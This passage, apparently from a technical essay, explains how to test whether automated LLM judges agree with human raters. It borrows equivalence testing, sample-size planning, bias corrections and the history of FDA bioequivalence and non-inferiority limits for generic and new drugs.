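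If a true difference $D$ exists, the judge has less room before it reaches the nearer limit, and the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\, \sigma^2}{(\delta - |D|)^2}$$

The table gives approximate numbers for 80% power, again with disagreement on 7% of cases.

| | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence, 90% interval, no true difference | 240 | 1,500 |
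| Equivalence, 95% interval, no true difference | 290 | 1,840 |
| Non-inferiority at the 5% level, no true difference | 170 | 1,080 |
| Equivalence, 90% interval, true difference of 1 point | 280 | 4,300 |

The bottom row matters most for planning because few judges will have exactly the same rate as people. A true gap of one point nearly triples the sample size needed to show agreement to within two points. A team that plans for no difference will often end up with an inconclusive study of an acceptable judge.

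The formula for a true difference is unreliable when that difference is very small, because it leaves out the chance of failing at the farther limit. For a difference close to zero and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives about 173 cases, but a study of that size has only 60% power. *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) reports the same weakness in a published formula that common software uses. In one setting with a small true difference and quite variable measurements, the formula gave a sample size of 50 volunteers for 80% power. The exact power with 50 volunteers was 72%, and the study needed 60 to reach 80%. The paper provides code for the exact calculation in drug studies. For a judge, a team can simulate the planned study a few thousand times and count how often the judge passes.

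### Margins chosen after the results

The example grader counts as equivalent to human raters at any margin above 9.3 points with 100 responses, or above 6.4 points with 1,000. Even the grader that passes every response would count as equivalent at a margin of 34 points when tested on 25 responses, 5 of them unsafe, because its 90% interval is −33 to −7.

If a researcher sees the interval first and then sets the margin just outside it, the judge cannot fail the test. The researcher can still report that the data exclude a shortfall of more than 9.3 points, with the usual 5% risk of error. But a claim of equivalence also requires having decided, before seeing the result, that a shortfall of that size would be harmless, and nobody did. Readers can apply their own margin to the published interval, whether or not the paper claims equivalence. A reader who could tolerate a shortfall of 10 points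 would accept the grader, while one who could tolerate only 3 would not.

The European Medicines Agency describes reading a conclusion off the interval as a series of tests at smaller and smaller margins, until the next one would fail. If the trial also has to test secondary outcomes, this can raise the overall rate of false positives, so the agency wants conclusions to rest on the margin in the protocol. It also says that researchers can rarely justify switching to a non-inferiority claim after a trial designed to show superiority has begun, because they will probably not have fixed a suitable margin and are often trying to rescue a failed trial. A team that looks for a difference between its judge and human raters, finds none, and only then adds an equivalence test is in much the same position.

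Sometimes a defensible margin would require more labels than a team can afford. For the same problem in drug trials, the draft guideline advises researchers to acknowledge that they can't demonstrate the claim to the expected standard. It rejects picking whatever margin the trial can achieve.

### Is the test too cautious?

Some statisticians think that TOST fails too many good products. When data are noisy, the 90% interval can be wider than the range between the two limits, and then no result can pass. With a standard error of 2.6 points, for example, a grader would fail at a margin of 4 even if it flagged exactly as many responses as people did. A wrong pass is then impossible, although the user was willing to accept a 5% risk of one, but so is a correct pass. Even when a pass is possible, it can be unlikely. Schuirmann calculated that when the margin is only twice the standard error,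 TOST passes two identical products slightly less than 25% of the time.

In *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) constructed a test that uses the part of the 5% risk that TOST leaves unused. It passes every study that TOST passes and some noisier ones, but still passes a product at the limit no more than 5% of the time. They call it unbiased because an equivalent product is always at least as likely to pass as one at the limit, which is not true of TOST. In one noisy setting, the new test nearly doubled the chance that two identical products would pass.

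The extra passes come from studies with very little information. Schuirmann had already criticised an earlier test of this kind, by Hauck and Anderson, whose p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. If those are 0.44 and 0.40, the study has not ruled out that the product is too weak or that it is too strong. But their difference is only 0.04, so the product passes. Values like these arise when the standard error is about five times the margin.

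Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, make the same objection to the unbiased test in a parable. A young statistician tells an emperor that his new test shows a quantity lies between −1 and 1, even though the data have an estimated variance of ten billion. The emperor dismisses him. Perlman and Wu conclude that unbiasedness and extra power are the wrong goals if they lead to such inferences, and that the remedy for a noisy study is more observations.

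Brown and colleagues knew of this criticism. They looked for a fundamental reason why a test should never pass very noisy data and did not find one, but they offered versions of their test without the most awkward passes. One version excludes studies above a certain level of noise, and another requires the observed difference itself to lie within the margin. Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, also favour tests optimised for power, to keep the number of patients as low as possible.

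That matters a lot when each observation is a patient, but less for automated judges, where another observation is usually just another label. The dispute also has little practical effect on well-planned studies. Brown and colleagues themselves report that the gain over TOST is negligible once power exceeds 80%. For a margin of 4 points and disagreement on 7% of cases, TOST reaches that power with about 375 labelled responses, if the judge and the raters truly flag at the same rate.

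## What must agree: average scores, single verdicts or the ranking of systems

The equivalence tests described so far mostly compare one number, the share of responses flagged. A team that says its judge agrees with people could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What has to match | A use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate | The share of responses flagged, or the average score | Reporting how often a system produces harmful responses |
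| Same verdicts | The verdict on each response | Blocking a response or sending it to a person |
| Same ranking | The order in which the judge and people place systems | Choosing the safer of two models |
| Interchangeability | The judge differs from a rater no more than another rater would | Replacing one member of a rating team |

### Equal rates, different cases

Suppose people flag 20 of 100 responses as unsafe and a judge also flags 20, but none of the same ones. The flag rates are identical, although the judge has missed every unsafe response and raised 20 false alarms. Its kappa is −0.25, which is worse than chance. The judge would narrowly fail an equivalence test on the flag rates at a margin of 10 points, because the 40 disagreements make the estimated difference noisy (the 90% interval runs from −10.4 to 10.4 points). With 1,000 responses in the same proportions, the interval shrinks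 to ±3.3 points and the judge passes even at a margin of 5.

Few real judges are that bad, but the example grader has a milder form of the same problem. It passed at a margin of 10 points while missing 30% of unsafe responses. If $\theta$ is the share of responses that are truly unsafe, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the gap between the grader's flag rate and people's is

$$D = (1-\theta)f - \theta m$$

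When 4% of responses are unsafe, the example grader's misses lower its flag rate by 1.2 points and its false alarms raise it by 1.2 points, so its flag rate matches the human raters' exactly. Labelling more responses then makes the grader more likely to pass the agreement test, whatever the margin. When 1% are unsafe, a grader that flags nothing has a flag rate only one point below the human raters'.

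Agreement case by case is a stronger claim than similar flag rates. The gap between two flag rates can't exceed the share of cases on which the verdicts differ, so a low rate of disagreement guarantees similar flag rates. The miss rate can still be high, as it is for the example grader, which disagrees with the human raters on only 7% of cases.

### Right order, wrong level

A judge can also put responses in the right order but score them too high or too low overall. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, describe a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, and a judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but if 7 is the lowest acceptable score, the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

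Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings by workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. Every set-up ordered pairs of responses better than chance, though the best got only about 66% right. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges found between 3.0% and 97.9% acceptable, depending on the set-up. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned model ordered 59.5% and 59.6% of pairs correctly, but their average scores differed by 4.4 points. Each response had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement is noise in the human ratings, but random noise would not move the averages this far.

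Ranking systems can be easier than measuring each system's share of unsafe responses accurately. If a judge has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate on every system, and flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, its flag rate rises with the true share of unsafe responses. With enough responses, even a poor judge that meets these conditions ranks the systems correctly.

The assumption of equal error rates is strong. Suppose 20% of system A's responses are unsafe, and the example grader misses 30% of them because the harm is subtle. System B's responses are unsafe 16% of the time, but the harm is blatant and the grader catches every case. With a false-alarm rate of 1.25% on both systems, the grader flags 15% of A's responses and about 17% of B's, so it wrongly ranks A as safer.

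Automated judges sometimes rank systems differently from human raters. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, ranked six chatbots using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They repeated the ranking on 100 random splits of the data. The full ranking matched the users' ranking in 86 splits with GPT-4.1 as the judge and in none with Gemini 3 Flash.

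A judge that orders responses more accurately doesn't necessarily agree better with human raters on average scores either. Lyu and Thompson gave one fine-tuned judge worked examples and showed it about five responses together instead of one at a time. The judge then ordered responses more accurately, but the correlation between its average scores for each task and the workers' fell from 0.215 to 0.096. Lyu and Thompson found the same reversal in a second set of tasks and workers, using criteria they had fixed in advance.

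### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

Drug regulators have faced the same question about what must match. The usual test for generic drugs establishes only average bioequivalence, meaning that the ratio of the generic's average exposure to the original's lies within fixed limits, usually 80 to 125%.

Around 1990 two American statisticians, Anderson and Hauck, asked whether drug products that match on average also match in individual patients. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* explains that they distinguished prescribability from switchability. Prescribability means that a doctor can start a new patient on either product because both are safe and effective. Switchability means that a patient already taking one product would get the same effect from the other.

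The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) added two versions of bioequivalence that go beyond averages.

| Version | What it compares | Closest claim about a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average exposure | Same flag rate or average score |
| Population | Average exposure and total variability | Same distribution of scores |
| Individual | Average exposure, variability within each person, and how far the difference between products varies from person to person | Interchangeability with a rater on the same case |

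The population version adds nothing for yes-or-no verdicts, because the flag rate determines their variability, but it can matter a great deal for graded scores. The average score from one of Lyu and Thompson's judges, GPT-OSS-120B, was within 0.12 points of the workers' average, but its scores were bunched more tightly, and it accepted 78.4% of responses while workers accepted 61.1%. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a correction can reproduce the human distribution exactly and still do badly on individual items, because it ignores which judge score and which human score belong to the same item.

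A drug can pass on average even when individual differences are large. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* cites a comparison of two versions of cyclosporine, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection. The generic met the average limits, but 18% of the individual ratios for total exposure and 38% for peak exposure were below 0.80.

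Some of that spread is ordinary variation between one dose and the next. The individual version allows for it by giving the same person the original product twice. If $T$ is a person's (logarithmic) exposure from the copy, and $R$ and $R'$ are the exposures from two doses of the original, the criterion rests on the ratio

$$\frac{E(T-R)^2}{E(R-R')^2}$$

where $E$ denotes the expected value. The copy is acceptable if it is not much further from the original than the original is from itself.

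This ratio applies directly to judges. For yes-or-no verdicts, the squared difference is 1 when two verdicts differ and 0 when they match, so the ratio is the rate at which the judge disagrees with a rater divided by the rate at which two raters disagree with each other. For the *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark, the two rates are 13.3% and 11.1%, so the ratio is 1.2. Calculating the ratio requires at least two people to label the same responses.

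A good result on one component of the ratio can hide a bad result on another. Suppose a copy gives a person exactly the same exposure every time, but that exposure differs from the person's average on the original by one standard deviation of the original's variation within that person. The ratio is then exactly 1, the same as for another dose of the original. A very consistent judge could likewise get a good ratio despite a systematic bias. The 2001 guidance limited such trade-offs by also requiring the estimated ratio of averages to lie between 80% and 125%.

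The FDA's draft revision, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), describes the individual version as "not currently used in the regulatory setting" and the population version as mainly a tool for certain laboratory studies. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a review of drugs for which small changes in exposure can matter, attributes the limited use of both versions partly to these trade-offs between components and partly to uncertainty about how to interpret the statistics and what evidence supports them. *Licensing of Generic Medicines* calls individual bioequivalence a theoretical concept that nobody has proven in clinical practice, and warns that it could lead to wide acceptance ranges. The ranges widen because the criterion is more lenient when the original product is itself variable. Similarly, a poor automated judge could look interchangeable with human raters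 if those raters often disagree with one another.

Regulators' return to averages only weakly supports testing judges on averages alone. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, which is a good reason to expect products with equal averages to behave similarly in most patients. There is no comparable reason to expect a language model and a person to flag the same responses just because they flag the same number.

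### Correcting the judge instead of certifying it

A team that needs only the overall rate may not have to show equivalence. If the team knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can calculate the true rate from the judge's flag rate. This is the strongest alternative to certifying a judge, because it works even when the judge is often wrong, as long as the team can measure how often.

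The sensitivity of a safety grader is the share of unsafe responses that it flags (one minus the miss rate), and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes (one minus the false-alarm rate). The flag rate $p$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true unsafe share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

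The example grader has a flag rate of 0.15, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.9875. The formula gives 0.1375 / 0.6875 = 0.20, which is the share that people flagged. The match is exact because the error rates and the flag rate come from the same 100 responses. The formula becomes useful when the grader processes thousands of responses that nobody has labelled.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to automated judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test cases and 200 human labels. For all but a few true rates, ordinary 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95%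 of the time.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to reach the same goal. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one, and lists a growing number of applications to AI evaluation. The basic version takes the judge's rate on the large sample and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on the labelled sample. For the example grader, that is 15% + (20% − 15%) = 20%. PPI++, a refinement, weights the judge's verdicts according to how well they predict the human labels, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

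If the example grader flags 15% of 10,000 more responses from the same source, every method estimates that 20% are unsafe, but with different precision. The intervals below use simple large-sample formulas.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels, no grader | 12% to 28% |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 13% to 27% |
| PPI++ | 15% to 25% |

PPI++ is more precise here because it also uses the share of unsafe responses in the labelled sample, which the older correction does not use. Leaving that share out is an advantage when the labelled sample comes from a different source from the responses being scored. If only 4% of the responses in a new batch are unsafe and the grader's error rates stay the same, the grader flags 4%. The older correction also gives 4%, but the basic prediction-powered estimate, using the old labels, adds 5 points and gives 9%. Lee and colleagues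 prefer the older correction for this reason.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* turns the idea into a way of planning a study. The judge rates all $N$ items, and people review a randomly chosen share $\pi$ of them. If $n^*$ human ratings would have been enough without a judge, the combined study is equally precise when

$$\frac{1}{n^*} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(1-R^2)\right]$$

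$R^2$ is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. For a target of $n^* = 200$ human ratings and an $R^2$ of 0.70, 2,000 judge ratings and 65 human reviews are enough. The number of human reviews can't fall below $n^*(1-R^2)$, or 60, however many items the judge rates. The estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor, because the researchers control which items people review. A judge can therefore be used without high agreement, although a poor one saves little work. With an $R^2$ of 0.1 and a target of 100, 400 judge ratings reduce the human reviews only to 92. The plan depends on a pilot study's estimate of $R^2$, and if that estimate is too high, the final result will be less precise than intended.

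The savings have often been small in practice. The judges that Lyu and Thompson studied predicted at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, which limits the possible reduction in the standard error to about 4%. Lee and colleagues tried seven models as judges on Chatbot Arena data, and each one made the estimate less precise than the same human labels alone would have. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did make the estimate more precise. When harm is rare, the judge must be very accurate for their correction to help. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses has to be right about 99% of the time for the correction to give a more precise estimate than the labels alone.

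### Single verdicts and differing error rates

Correcting the overall rate doesn't correct individual verdicts. After correcting the example grader's rate from 15% to 20%, the team knows that some of the 85 responses the grader passed are unsafe, but not which ones. If the grader is used to block unsafe responses, the 6 it missed still get through.

An accurate corrected average isn't evidence that the judge can tell good responses from bad ones. Lyu and Thompson adjusted their judges' outputs to predict how likely a worker was to accept each response, and the predicted overall acceptance rate came within 0.1 percentage points of the workers' rate. A constant calculated from the human labels, without a judge, did about as well.

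A correction measured on one system may be wrong for another, which can also distort comparisons between them. If the team corrects system B's flag rate of 17.05% with the error rates from system A, it gets 23%, when the true rate is 16%. The correction makes B look 3 points worse than A, up from about 2 points before, although B is really 4 points better. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Youden's J), so the weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies this kind of error.

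Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal on real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Mistral Large, as the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident mistake but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points rather than 4.8.

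Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing a correction between systems, but one that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the confidence interval for that gap excluded zero.

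Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking a correction on a small labelled sample from every new system and not reporting an absolute score if the check fails. In their experiment, which used reference labels from GPT-5 instead of people, three ordinary variants of a system passed the check and a deliberately unhelpful one failed. But the check tests only whether the correction's average error is zero, so a team that wants to reuse a correction on a new system needs an equivalence test instead.

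## How the limits for generic drugs were set

Someone has to choose the margin for an equivalence test. For most generic drugs, the FDA has used limits of 80 to 125% since 1992. Regulators set them through clinical judgment, two decades of trial and error, and some preference for round numbers. They have since tightened the limits for some drugs and loosened them for others.

### What the studies measure

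Most bioequivalence studies use a crossover design, in which the same healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original, in random order. The FDA's guidance for makers of generics, *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), recommends taking 12 to 18 blood samples for each dose and waiting more than five half-lives between doses (a half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug). Researchers plot the drug's concentration in the blood against time. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and the highest point (Cmax) measures peak exposure.

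Giving both products to the same person removes a large source of noise. Total exposure is

$$AUC = \frac{f \cdot D}{CL}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream, $D$ is the dose and $CL$ is clearance, a measure of how fast the body removes the drug. Clearance depends on the person and $f$ depends on the product. If one person takes the same dose of both products, and clearance is the same both times, then $D$ and $CL$ cancel and the ratio of the two areas is the ratio of the fractions absorbed. Having a judge and human raters label the same responses has a similar advantage, because the difficulty of each response affects both.

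Peak exposure is meant to reflect how fast the body absorbs the drug, but BEBAC points out that it also depends on how much the body absorbs, and that it barely changes even when the speed changes substantially.

A copy passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average exposure to the original's lies entirely between 80.00 and 125.00%, normally for both total and peak exposure. The averages are geometric means, which come from averaging logarithms. In BEBAC's example of 12 volunteers, the ratio is 103.14% and the interval runs from 87.40 to 121.73%, so the copy passes today, although it failed the old 80/20 power rule.

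### Why the upper limit is 125

The limits look lopsided, but they treat the two products alike. If the copy gives 80% of the original's exposure, the original gives 125% of the copy's, because 1/0.80 = 1.25. On a logarithmic scale the limits are −0.223 and +0.223, the same distance on either side of zero, which is the logarithm of a ratio of 1. Researchers analyse logarithms because exposure is a product of several factors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

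$$\ln AUC = \ln f + \ln D - \ln CL$$

In the 1980s the limits were 80 to 120%, and researchers applied them to untransformed data. Keeping those limits on a logarithmic scale would have slightly favoured weaker copies, because the product most likely to pass would have had a true ratio of $\sqrt{0.80 \times 1.20}$, or about 98%, rather than 100%.

BEBAC describes three camps in the argument over what to do instead. One wanted to keep the range 40 points wide, from about 82 to 122%. Another refused to raise the upper limit above 120%, which implies a lower limit of 83.3%. The winning camp kept the lower limit of 80% and accepted its reciprocal, 125%, as the upper limit, partly because these were "nice numbers". The choice mattered for borderline products. The product tested on BEBAC's 12 volunteers had an interval that ends at 121.73%, so it would have passed under the first and third proposals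 and failed under the second.

Participants at a 1989 conference also disagreed about whether to use logarithms. In a poll, a third said never and a third said always. The rest would have run both analyses and reported whichever gave the narrower interval.

### What a pass means

As in any equivalence test that uses a 90% interval, a generic drug exactly at either limit passes at most 5% of the time, and one beyond the limits passes even less often.

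The whole interval has to fit inside the limits, so the observed ratio must be well inside them. People often miss this and read the rule as permission for generics to differ from the original by 20% or more. In a study of 24 volunteers whose exposure varies by 25% from dose to dose within a person, the observed ratio must lie between about 90 and 111%. The table gives approximate chances of passing such a study and the number of volunteers needed to raise the chance to 80%.

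| True ratio | Chance of passing with 24 volunteers | Volunteers needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 24 |
| 95% | 74% | 28 |
| 90% | 48% | 56 |
| 85% | 21% | 206 |
| 80% | 5% | No number is enough |

The rule allows a copy that is truly 10 or 15% weaker, but getting it approved would be expensive, and a company would usually do better to fix the product. The limits apply to the concentration of the drug in the blood, not the amount in the tablet. The FDA recommends that the measured drug content of the two batches in a study differ by no more than 5%.

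The 5% limit on the chance of wrongly approving a copy applies to a single study. If a company could run 14 independent studies of a copy exactly at the equivalence limit and submit only the best, it would have about an even chance of approval. The FDA therefore requires applicants to report all their bioequivalence studies of the same formulation, including failed ones.

### Where the 20% came from

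Around 1970, doctors found that products with the same drug and labelled dose could have very different effects. Patients taking phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, were poisoned after a manufacturer replaced one inactive ingredient with another. In 1971 the FDA investigated a generic version of the heart drug digoxin and found that the manufacturer mixed it by rolling a 55-gallon drum across the floor. The tablets contained between 10% and 156% of the labelled dose.

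A 1972 guideline required the generic's average area under the curve (AUC) to be within 20% of the original's, according to a history by Jerome Skelly that BEBAC quotes. At first, staff measured the area by plotting the curve on special paper, cutting it out and weighing it.

The 20% came from judgment rather than calculation. In its 2022 draft guidance, the FDA attributes the present limits to "a clinical judgment" that a product outside them should not reach the market. That judgment concerns how a difference in drug exposure affects patients, so it doesn't justify using 20% for an automated judge.

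Over the next two decades the statistical test changed several times, but the 20% limit mostly stayed. Besides the 80/20 power rule, the FDA used a 75/75 rule, under which at least 75% of volunteers had to have an individual ratio between 75% and 125%. In BEBAC's example, the product just passes this rule, with nine of 12 volunteers in that range, one of them at exactly 75%. The other three got 54–77% more exposure from the copy than from the original. Critics objected immediately that a highly variable product could pass by chance.

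Some researchers simply tested for a significant difference. BEBAC recounts a study of three generic versions of phenytoin, all approved and sold in Austria, where patients had suffered poisoning. The journal's reviewers insisted on a significance test, which they considered the state of the art. One generic gave about a third more exposure than the original, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15), so the study counted it as equivalent. Under today's rule, that generic fails, with an interval of 96 to 203%, and so do the other two. Such a mistake is especially worrying with phenytoin, because its blood concentration does not rise in proportion to the dose, and repeated doses of a stronger version could become toxic.

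At a hearing in 1986 the FDA confirmed that it wanted two one-sided tests, or the equivalent confidence interval, with a limit of 20%. It added that some drugs might need a limit of 10%. European regulators adopted the 80 to 125% range in a guideline of December 1991, and the FDA did so in July 1992.

### Is the figure arbitrary?

BEBAC calls the 20% arbitrary, "as is any other" figure. Schütz, Labes and Wolfsegger (2022), in *Critical Remarks on Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence*, agree, and describe bioequivalence as an improvised answer to an urgent problem of the 1970s. Schütz works at BEBAC, so this is not an independent opinion. But they also defend the limits as having worked. They see no evidence that switching between originals and generics has harmed patients, apart from case reports about drugs with little room for error in dosing.

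In the early 1980s, makers of original drugs tried to discredit bioequivalence studies by comparing their results with those of large trials in patients. BEBAC reports that the attempt failed because the two kinds of study agreed on which products passed and which failed.

The good record of generics is decent evidence that the system as a whole works, but much weaker evidence that 20% is the right limit. Copies close to the limits rarely pass, so most generics on the market probably differ from the original by far less than 20%. Their record therefore shows little about what a true difference of 20% would do, or whether 15% or 25% would have been a better limit. The lack of evident problems is also stronger evidence if someone has looked hard for them.

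A better argument for the limits, arbitrary or not, is that they are public and the same for every applicant before any data exist, so a company can't widen them after seeing its results. Regulators apply them to the second decimal place, so an interval that ends at 125.01% fails. BEBAC mocks this strictness with a story about an imaginary Dutch assessor, set when the Netherlands exempted some older drugs from testing in people. In the morning the assessor approves a paracetamol tablet for the Dutch market without any such study, and in the afternoon rejects the same tablet in a European application because its interval ends at 125.01%. The difference between 125.00% and 125.01% is not medically important, but any firm limit will produce cases like this.

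### Tighter limits when small differences do harm

The same difference in exposure can be trivial for one drug and dangerous for another, which makes a single limit harder to defend. The FDA defines a narrow therapeutic index drug as one for which small differences in dose or concentration may lead to serious treatment failure, or to side effects that are life-threatening or cause lasting disability. The blood thinner warfarin is an example. According to FDA slides, doctors often adjust doses of these drugs by less than 20%. A generic that is 15% too strong could therefore affect a patient as much as a deliberate change of dose.

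The FDA has used tighter criteria for these drugs since 2012, as Anim Anno, Mina and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on the Impact of U.S. FDA's Narrow Therapeutic Index Bioequivalence Criteria*, recount. Each volunteer takes each product twice, which shows how much a person's exposure varies between doses of the same product. The limits then depend on that variation, a method called reference scaling. Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, gives the condition as

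$$|\mu_T - \mu_R| < \ln(\Delta) \cdot \frac{\sigma_{WR}}{\sigma_{W0}}$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_R$ are the average logarithms of exposure from the copy and the original, and $\sigma_{WR}$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of exposure across doses of the original in the same person. The regulator chooses the constants $\Delta$ and $\sigma_{W0}$, which are 1/0.9 and 0.10 for narrow-index drugs.

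When the original's standard deviation is 0.10, which corresponds to about 10% variation between doses, the limits are 90.00 to 111.11%. They are 94.9 to 105.4% for a standard deviation of 0.05, and 85.4 to 117.1% for 0.15. They can't widen indefinitely, because the copy also has to pass the ordinary test at 80 to 125%.

The copy must pass a third test, which compares variability, because a copy with the right average could still give a patient too much one day and too little the next. The study must show that the copy's standard deviation within a person is less than 2.5 times the original's. The upper end of a 90% interval for the ratio has to be below 2.5, so with 24 volunteers the observed ratio can't exceed about 1.75. The test keeps one element of population and individual bioequivalence, which also took variability into account.

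Other regulators do this differently. The European Medicines Agency, for example, tightens the permitted difference to 10% without scaling it.

### Wider limits for highly variable drugs

The FDA calls a drug highly variable if exposure to it varies by 30% or more between doses in the same person and it doesn't have a narrow therapeutic index. Even a copy identical to the original has trouble passing the ordinary test, because this variation widens the interval. To give such a copy an 80% chance of passing, a study needs 24 volunteers at 25% variation and nearly 80 at 50%.

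The FDA lets companies use the scaling formula for these drugs too, with $\Delta$ = 1.25 and $\sigma_{W0}$ = 0.25. Scaling begins when the estimated standard deviation of the original reaches 0.294, or about 30% variation. At a standard deviation of 0.50, the limits are 64 to 156%. As a safeguard, the observed ratio must still lie between 80 and 125%.

Schuirmann credits the justification to Leslie Benet. Clinical trials showed that the original drug was safe and effective even though patients' exposure to it varied widely from one dose to the next, so patients must be able to tolerate that variation. This argument doesn't transfer easily to automated judges. A developer might want a wider margin on questions where human raters often disagree, but their disagreement doesn't show that errors on those questions are harmless.

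Schütz and colleagues work through a study in which total exposure to the drug varied by about 35% between doses of the original. For the FDA's method, $\sigma_{WR}$ is 0.344, so the limit on the logarithmic scale is 0.223 × 0.344 / 0.25 = 0.307, which corresponds to a ratio of about 136%. Other regulators' methods give different limits for the same data.

| Method | Limits for this study |
|---|---|
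| Ordinary, without scaling | 80.00–125.00% |
| World Health Organization | 76.93–129.99% |
| Gulf states | 75.00–133.33% |
| FDA | 73.6–135.9% |

The copy's interval, from about 102 to 117%, fits inside all of these limits, so this copy didn't need the wider ones. However, the interval excludes 100%, and BEBAC reports that Danish regulators once required it to include 100%. Under that rule, this copy would have failed, and a copy could fail for even a small difference if the study measured it precisely.

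Scaling the limits can make a copy that should fail more likely to pass, because the study that tests the copy also sets the limits. If a drug's true variation is 30%, right at the threshold, roughly half of all studies will overestimate the variation and apply limits that are too wide. Schütz and colleagues simulated a million studies for each setting, using copies that should fail. The FDA's method passed a copy with a true ratio of 125% about 13% of the time with 24 volunteers and about 17% with 48, although the intended maximum is 5%. The European method, which widens the limits more slowly and stops at 69.84 to 143.19%, reached about 8%.

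How serious this is depends on which copies should fail. FDA scientists have proposed treating the limits as wider from a standard deviation of 0.25, although the agency's procedure doesn't widen them until 0.294. Under that proposal, a true ratio of 125% is acceptable for a drug with 30% variation, and the highest error rate in the simulations falls to about 6.6%. Schütz and colleagues dismiss this as a mathematical trick, since the FDA doesn't approve products under those conditions. Their objection is reasonable, but even by their own measure the problem is confined to drugs near the threshold. For drugs that are clearly more variable, the FDA's method passes fewer than 5% of the copies that should fail.

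Their preferred remedy is for regulators to pool the variability estimates they already hold from many studies and publish fixed, wider limits for each drug. A company would then know its limits before starting a study, and noise in that study could no longer widen them and make the test easier to pass.

The FDA has kept reference scaling. In May, the FDA (2026) announced the final version of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, which replaces the 2001 guidance. The new document includes the scaling methods for narrow-index and highly variable drugs, and clarifies the advice on sample sizes and outliers. Under the accompanying guidance for makers of generics, the ordinary limits remain 80.00 to 125.00%, and companies should not remove a volunteer's data just because a statistical test marks that volunteer as an outlier.

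## How regulators decide how much worse a new treatment may be

For a new drug, unlike most generics, regulators work out a margin case by case, starting from how much good the existing treatment does.

The most direct way to show that a new drug works is to compare it with a placebo. This is unethical if patients on the placebo would go without a treatment that prevents death or irreversible harm. In that case, researchers run a non-inferiority trial, in which every patient gets either the new drug or an established one. The new drug passes if the data rule out that it is worse than the established drug by a set margin or more.

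The name suggests that a drug that passes is about as good as the established one, but the usual aim is more modest. According to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a pass is meant to show that the new drug is effective, which is to say that it would have beaten a placebo. The argument is indirect:

$$T - P = (T - C) + (C - P)$$

Here $T$, $C$ and $P$ are the average results with the new drug, the established drug and a placebo. The new trial estimates $T - C$, and earlier trials estimate $C - P$. If the established drug beats placebo by at least 10 points and the new drug is less than 4 points worse than the established drug, then the new drug beats placebo by more than 6 points, even though nobody in the new trial took a placebo.

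### M1 and M2

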